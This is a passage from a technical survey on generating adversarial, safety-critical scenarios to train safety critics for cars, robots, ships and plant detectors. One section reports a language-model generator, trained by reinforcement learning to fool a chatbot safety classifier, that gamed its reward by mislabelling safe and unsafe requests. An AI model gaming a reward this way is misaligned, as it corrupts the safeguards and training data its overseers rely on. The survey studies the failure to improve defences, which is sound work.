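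*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) keeps an attack only if there is an escape that allows one second to react and passes at least 4 metres from the attacker. This test rejected 15% of the attacks. Training on 50 of the remaining scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, cut one planner's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and another's from 37.5% to 19.2%. These results reflect the whole method, including attacks designed for each planner, so they do not show how much the avoidability test contributed. *CriticalScenes* (2026) applies a narrower test to head-on approaches, where braking alone is not enough, and rejects the scenario if the tested car cannot steer clear.

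Discarding every unavoidable crash works for training driving policies, but a safety critic also needs examples of states where a crash can no longer be avoided, just as it needs the borderline roads on which simulators disagree. Without them, it may never learn that a van 30 cm away and turning inwards means a collision. Developers could instead keep the crash and label the states after the van swerves as certain to end in a collision. They should label the states before the swerve with only the small risk that a real van would swerve.

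### Simulated disturbances on real equipment

A direct way to check a disturbance is to reproduce it physically. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, did this with PARAPET, a tool that searches in simulation for ways to stop an automated car from recognising a stop sign. The adversary could print a pattern on parts of the sign and change its height and angle, but not its octagonal shape. The search also favoured changes that people were less likely to notice.

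PARAPET scored each altered sign against a protection that compared two image detectors with a map of known stop signs. A search of 150 rounds found no sign that defeated the protection. The team then printed three of the signs, with low, average and high scores, and drove a real vehicle towards them in a car park. The scores differed from those in simulation (one sign scored 0.82 instead of 0.68), but the ranking was the same. With only three signs, the rankings would match by chance one time in six.

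Blakely (2026) made a larger comparison with industrial equipment in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. He applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process with 53 channels (sensor readings and control signals) and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels, then ran 11 detectors on both.

Each channel had its own admissible range and maximum rate of change. On the simulator, the process description supplied limits for only two channels, reactor pressure and reactor temperature. The other 51 ranges came from the values observed in normal operation, with some padding. The maximum rates were twice the fastest change observed on each channel, which Blakely calls a heuristic, not a result from physics. The real plant had no declared limits for any channel, so its ranges also came from its records.

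The simulator's ceilings ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 units per second, so a single ceiling for all channels would not have worked. The simulator used these ceilings to set the speed of only one disturbance, a drifting sensor.

Blakely generated each disturbance at four levels of severity. The mildest stayed within the channel's normal operating range, the second spread across the admissible range, and the third clustered near the limits of the admissible range. The fourth could exceed those limits, although in the main tests he moved such values back inside them.

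The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged at the second level. The detectors are either classical, using standard statistical methods, or neural networks. The alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
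| Oscillation in the flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes to operators' settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Linked channels shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Growing sensor noise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drifting sensor with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

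Nearly all the neural detectors that did well on the simulator failed on the plant. The ranking of individual detectors was more consistent, though about 22% of pairs changed order. The simulator and the plant involve different processes, so the study cannot show that simulation caused the drop.

The detectors also trained only on undisturbed data, so they could not have learned the distinguishing features of the generated disturbances the way a safety critic might. The results therefore show only that success on simulated disturbances is weak evidence of success on real equipment.

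One detector looked for rapid changes in sensor readings, so when a disturbance froze a sensor at an abnormal value, the detector rated it less suspicious than a healthy sensor, whose readings always vary a little. A critic that had learned to associate danger with impossible jumps could make the same mistake.

The study also shows why limits on each channel are not enough. Blakely wrote the disturbances into recorded data, so when a disturbance changed a valve command, the controller did not respond and the channels downstream did not adjust. Every value could be within its limits even though the working plant would not produce that combination. He notes that the simulator could have calculated these responses, but he did not use it that way.

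### Hazards outside the limits

The main objection to limits drawn from past data is that they exclude hazards that have not happened yet. In Blakely's plant records, for example, 96.4% of the labelled segments showed steady operation and none showed start-up, shutdown or trouble. A range based on these records could exclude values that occur in a normal start-up or a real emergency. Similarly, if nobody leaned on the delivery robot's lid while the company was recording, the limit for forces on the lid would be almost zero, which would create a coverage gap.

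One reply is to use past data only to set the size of a disturbance and to choose the kinds another way. Blakely's nine disturbances, two of which the simulator could not reproduce, came from an analysis of how the plant's controls could fail. The delivery company could likewise list people leaning on the lid as a hazard before it happens.

Developers can also base the size of a disturbance on physics or equipment limits. A person's weight gives a better limit for the force on the lid than the company's logs do, and a car's maximum braking applies even on roads where nobody has tested it. But such limits may be missing, as they were for 51 of the simulator's channels and all of the plant's.

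Developers could also test the critic beyond the limits without training it on the results. Blakely's fourth level of severity, applied without moving values back inside the range, could be used for this. The critic would not learn its risk estimates from impossible events, but developers would still see how it reacts to extreme ones. They could then investigate any failures that might be real and extend the limits.

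A critic and its fallback policy may also cope with disturbances larger than those in training. In *MAGICS* (2024), a four-legged robot trained in simulation against pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then pulled the real robot from different angles, with a peak force above 120 newtons, and it stayed upright throughout the 25-second test. A robot trained by an earlier method with the same 50-newton limit failed at a lower peak force, so the limit alone did not determine the result. The test used stronger pulls but did not include a new kind of hazard, such as a foot caught in a drain.

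## Keeping generated failures probable

A limit on the size of a disturbance doesn't account for how likely the disturbance is. A gust that the delivery robot meets every week and one that it might meet once in a century can both fall within the limit, and an adversary will use the rarer gust if it tips the robot more reliably. Developers can instead score how likely each generated failure is, so that the generator is more likely to use common causes than far-fetched ones.

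### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. The adversary that works backward from a crash in a detailed simulator, described earlier, uses this method. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the disturbances that

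maximise p(x<sub>0</sub> | s<sub>0</sub>) · p(x<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) · … · p(x<sub>T−1</sub> | s<sub>T−1</sub>), subject to s<sub>T</sub> being a failure

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t, x<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at that step, and p is the probability of that disturbance in that state, or the probability density if disturbances are continuous.

A reinforcement learning adversary can solve this problem with the right reward. At every step before the last, it receives log p(x | s). Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end of the run, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. When the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the adversary first finds a failure and then makes it more probable.

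Suppose the sideways gusts on the delivery robot are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A gust of z standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2 compared with still air. One gust of six standard deviations therefore lowers it by 18, while three gusts of two standard deviations lower it by 3 × 2 = 6. The difference is 12, so a fall that needs the single large gust is about e<sup>12</sup>, or 160,000, times less likely than a fall that needs the three smaller ones. Limiting each gust to six standard deviations allows both falls, while a limit of three excludes the first but still allows twenty gusts of three standard deviations in a row, which lower the log-likelihood by 90.

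The probabilities can come from experts or from data. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They took the probabilities of the pilots' own manoeuvres from a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. The search found near collisions, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

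Some of the failures were clearly useful. In a few encounters between three aircraft, the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The system's developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and searched for near collisions that occurred with only one of them. If the other system prevents a near collision in the same encounter, the failure was probably avoidable, although the pilots' later movements can differ between the two simulations. The search found 28 such cases for ACAS X and 39 for the older system, out of 27,000 flight paths each.

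The method sets no minimum probability, so if only a gust of twelve standard deviations could tip the delivery robot, the search would return that gust as the most likely failure. It also doesn't score how probable the starting state is. In one near collision, Lee and colleagues were not sure the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor measure of total risk. Suppose one way of tipping over has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a thousand others each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search returns the first, but the others together are 100 times as likely. A critic trained only on the most likely failure would have a coverage gap that includes most of the risk.

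### Errors in the tail

A model fitted to ordinary data is less reliable for the rare events that failures tend to depend on. In the gust example, the factor of 160,000 comes entirely from the assumption that gusts follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the gusts really follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Scaled to the same standard deviation, its density is proportional to 1/(1 + z²)². One gust of six standard deviations then lowers the density by a factor of 1,369, and three gusts of two standard deviations lower it by a factor of 15,625. The fall caused by the single large gust is therefore about 11 times more likely than the fall caused by three smaller ones, although it seemed 160,000 times less likely under the normal distribution.

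Both curves put about 95% or 96% of gusts within two standard deviations, so a rough check of everyday weather would not distinguish them. Beyond six standard deviations, the normal curve predicts about one gust in 500 million and the other predicts about one in 500. Ten thousand recorded gusts would be enough to show a difference that large, but they would probably not include an event that happens once in a million gusts.

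Ignoring dependence between disturbances causes a similar error. If a single gust lasts for three time steps and produces three readings of two standard deviations, it should count as one event with a log-likelihood penalty of 2. A model that treats the readings as independent gives them a total penalty of 6, which makes the fall look about 55 times less likely than it is.

Errors can also make a failure look too likely. In some of the near collisions, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged that these manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive early alerts about nearby traffic and the simulator did not include those alerts. A critic trained on these encounters using the model's probabilities would overestimate the danger of two aircraft passing at different heights.

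### Probable failures with too little noise

Maximising the likelihood can itself produce an artifact. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. The team set their probabilities by hand, using normal distributions centred on zero.

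The team compared two adversaries. One was a tree search that chose among random seeds, so its disturbances were random draws. The other was a neural network that learned to choose the disturbances more directly. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more probable collision by the team's measure.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, ignoring sensor noise | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
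| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from it | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Much of the neural network's advantage came from removing sensor noise, which the tree search could not fully do. Zero is the most probable value for each sensor error, so a search for the most probable failure removes every error that does not help cause the failure, even though real sensors never go a hundred steps without an error.

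Over 100 steps with one normally distributed sensor error each, the errors typically lower the log-likelihood by a total of 50. A single gust of ten standard deviations lowers it by the same amount, so a run with perfect readings and one such gust scores about as well as an ordinary run with no gust. The failure looks probable, but it has the same unnaturally smooth readings that revealed the delivery robot's falls as simulated. Koren and colleagues did not train a safety critic on their collisions, so nobody has tested whether one would learn to rely on these smooth readings. Developers could avoid the problem by letting the adversary choose only the gusts, drawing the sensor noise at random, and keeping a failure only if it recurs with fresh noise.

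The team's measure was also only a substitute for probability. It gave each disturbance a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the distance from the average in standard deviations. One gust of six standard deviations gets a penalty of 1.9, and three gusts of two get a total of 3.3. The adversary would therefore select the fall caused by the single large gust, even though it is 160,000 times less likely under the normal curve.

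The hand-set model also assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does, so in the second scenario the pedestrian could walk into the car's path with almost no penalty. This exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. In the other two scenarios, the team blamed the pedestrian, so a test of whether the car could have avoided the collisions might have rejected them.

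### Learning what ordinary traffic looks like

Real pedestrians and drivers react to one another, and a separate bell curve for each person cannot represent those reactions. A *learned traffic prior* is a model trained on recorded traffic to estimate how likely a set of movements is, given the road and everyone on it. SaFeR, described earlier, uses one.

STRIVE, a driving-scenario generator from 2022, uses a traffic model that represents possible movements as latent codes and can turn those codes back into paths. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the codes until another vehicle collides with the tested car, while a penalty keeps the codes probable under the model. It then runs a second search for a way the tested car could have avoided the collision.

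Searching through codes makes it harder to produce a car that slides sideways or jumps between lanes, because the model learned to produce paths like the recorded ones. But ordinary recordings contain few crashes, so the model has to extrapolate in the last moments before a collision, when accuracy matters most for a critic. The search can also find a code that counts as probable but produces a movement no driver would make.

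### When no probabilities are available

Sometimes developers have no usable probabilities. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving program on a simulated motorway. Their adversary chose one of five actions, such as braking or changing lanes, for each of the eight nearest cars. That gives 390,625 combinations per step, and the cars' choices depend on one another.

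They replaced the likelihood with human judgement. People labelled states as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. For each new state, the network made several slightly different predictions, with a mean of μ and a variance of σ². The adversary's reward at each step was

(1 − σ²) · β · μ + σ² · h

where β is a scaling constant and h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead. The less certain the network is, the more the reward relies on h. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The network's term always keeps at least three quarters of its full weight.

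In one of two road situations, the median share of time steps that broke a published set of safe-driving rules rose from 21% with h alone to 32% with the new reward. Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried rewarding states in which the driving program's best action was much better than its average one, but this improved results only slightly. That measure rates steady driving between two other cars as critical, because any other action would cause a crash. It can miss an unavoidable crash, because all actions are then equally bad.

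The human labels made the failures more dangerous, but nothing in the reward makes them more probable. A network that recognises dangerous states is also nearly a safety critic itself. If it guides the generator, the new failures will mostly show dangers that the labellers recognised, and a critic trained on them will miss any dangers the labellers missed.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, kept a likelihood term but used it to measure smooth steering. Their adversary directs two ships towards a third, which has a collision-avoidance system. The adversary can give each of the two ships up to five new waypoints, with each turn limited to 30°. The likelihood term uses a normal curve centred on zero to score how much each turn differs from the last.

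A smooth course can still be rare, and another part of the reward increases when the ships steer towards a collision. The weight on smoothness also grows with each waypoint, so an abrupt change is penalized less early in the run than later. A true log-likelihood would weight every step equally.

The best version of the adversary caused collisions in 66.8% of the 100 traffic situations used in training, averaged over five training runs. The avoidance system could respond to only one ship at a time, so attacks by two ships exposed a real weakness. But when Sitorus and colleagues made the system turn left instead of right, one trained adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Further training against both the left-turning and right-turning systems brought the rate to 55%. Many of the original failures therefore depended on the fixed right turn. A critic trained on them could learn when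 turning right is dangerous and misjudge a ship that turns left.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Adaptive stress testing prioritizes finding failures and uses probability only to rank them. Other methods balance finding a failure against keeping it probable, so their results depend on how heavily they penalize improbable failures.

Suppose the adversary earns 12 points for tipping the delivery robot and loses λ points for each unit by which its gusts lower the log-likelihood. On an open street, three gusts of two standard deviations tip the robot and lower the log-likelihood by 6. On a sheltered street with one gap between the buildings, tipping it takes a single gust of six standard deviations, which lowers the log-likelihood by 18. With λ = 0.5, the adversary tips the robot on both streets. With λ = 1, it does so only on the open street, and with λ = 3, on neither.

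At λ = 1, the penalty leaves the critic with no training examples of falls at the gap. If gusts actually follow the curve with heavier tails, these falls are the more common of the two hazards.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which trained a reward model on synthetic trajectories, also tested this weight. Its method, ReQueST, chooses each imagined trajectory, τ, to maximise

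J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p is the probability that a model of the environment gives to the trajectory, and J measures how useful a label for it would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which several classifiers disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest and those least like earlier ones. The high-reward trajectories can expose dangers that the classifiers mistake for success, and the low-reward ones supply more unsafe examples. A user then labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct answers played the user.

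In the navigation task, the agent started in one corner of the map during training and in the opposite corner, close to a trap, during testing. Two comparison methods trained their classifiers only on labelled real experience from the training corner. Those classifiers recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's classifier recognised all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

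This result required λ = 0, which let each imagined trajectory jump from the starting corner to any point on the map in a single step. The real agent could cover at most a hundredth of the map's width in one step. Under the strictest setting, which allowed only movements the model predicted, ReQueST could not have reached the trap. The researchers had designed the task that way as a check.

The impossible jumps did no harm because the label depended only on where the agent landed. A safety critic trained on them would wrongly treat the starting corner as one step from failure, and with γ at 0.9, its update rule would pull the value of that jump towards 0.9. Training a critic therefore requires plausible transitions as well as correctly labelled states.

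In a car-racing game with image input, the strictest setting worked best. When the search could choose the images freely, the trajectories were incomprehensible even with a heavy penalty. The researchers therefore started each trajectory from a real recorded state and kept its later steps closer to the model's predictions. The low-reward trajectories, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, contributed most, because without them the classifier had few unsafe states to learn from.

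In a third test, on handwritten digits, an intermediate weight worked best. The car-racing agent faced the same conditions in training and testing, but conditions changed sharply in the other two tasks. The best weight therefore seems to depend on how much deployment will differ from training, which developers often don't know in advance. When the navigation and digit tests used the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than labelling real experience, and sometimes did worse.

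Researchers at DeepMind later tried ReQueST in a 3D simulation with labels from real people, and their agent behaved unsafely far less often than one trained by standard reinforcement learning. Other work tests plausibility differently, with RENEW using human judgements of realism and UNISafe using ensemble disagreement.

### A text generator that drifted into gibberish

An example from language models shows what can happen when this penalty is too weak. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained a small classifier to detect unsafe requests to a chatbot. A larger language model generated examples for it and received a higher reward the more wrong the classifier was.

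When reinforcement learning was loosely constrained and the rewards lacked variety, the generator collapsed quickly. Once it moved too far from its base model, it produced long strings of "and", quotation marks and hash signs, or code comments that repeated one phrase. No user would send such requests, so a classifier trained on them would learn little about real ones.

The team then used a method called GRPO, which restrains the generator in two ways. It limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of an output, and it subtracts a penalty of

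β · D<sub>KL</sub>(new generator ‖ previous generator)

from the reward. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the team set β to 0.01. Because the formula compares the generator with its previous version instead of the original model, many small changes could still add up to a large one.

The text stayed readable, but the generator learned another way to earn reward. It wrote unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, so the classifier's correct answers counted as errors. A penalty on improbable text cannot prevent this, because the text is fluent and only its label is false.

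The classifier did not benefit. Before it trained on any of this generator's examples, it scored 0.69 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Its F1 score fell to 0.57 after training on examples from a generator fine-tuned on difficult cases, stayed there after one round of adversarial training, and fell to 0.47 after a second. A measure that covers all alarm thresholds rose from 0.74 to 0.78 with the fine-tuned generator, then fell to 0.69 after the second adversarial round.

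Filtering worked better in a separate experiment. Ilin and colleagues kept only synthetic requests whose numerical representations were close to those of real requests with the same label. The F1 score rose from 0.55 with a million unfiltered examples to 0.77 with the smaller filtered set. Since the filter compares examples within each class, it may also remove some false labels. But it requires real unsafe examples, and it would probably discard a new kind of attack that resembles none of them.

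### Training on rare failures without exaggerating them

Developers can keep a critic's risk estimates realistic without discarding improbable failures. They can generate these failures often and give each one less weight in training. The weight is the probability of the disturbance in reality divided by its probability in the generator.

Suppose, as before, that one van in 1,000 swerves into the delivery robot while overtaking it, and that the generator makes half of all vans swerve. Each run with a swerve gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each run without one gets 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 generated runs, the 500 crashes have a total weight of 1 and the 500 safe runs have a total weight of 999. The critic trains on many swerves but still learns that the risk of a crash before any swerve begins is about 1 in 1,000.

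Weighting generated failures by their probability requires a generator that draws disturbances at random with known probabilities. An adversary that always picks the most likely failure doesn't provide those probabilities, and neither does a reward based on human labels. The weights will also be wrong if the generator's probabilities for rare events are wrong. If the generator is set to make one van in 1,000 swerve and the real rate is one in 100, the critic will underestimate the risk tenfold, however many swerves it is trained on.
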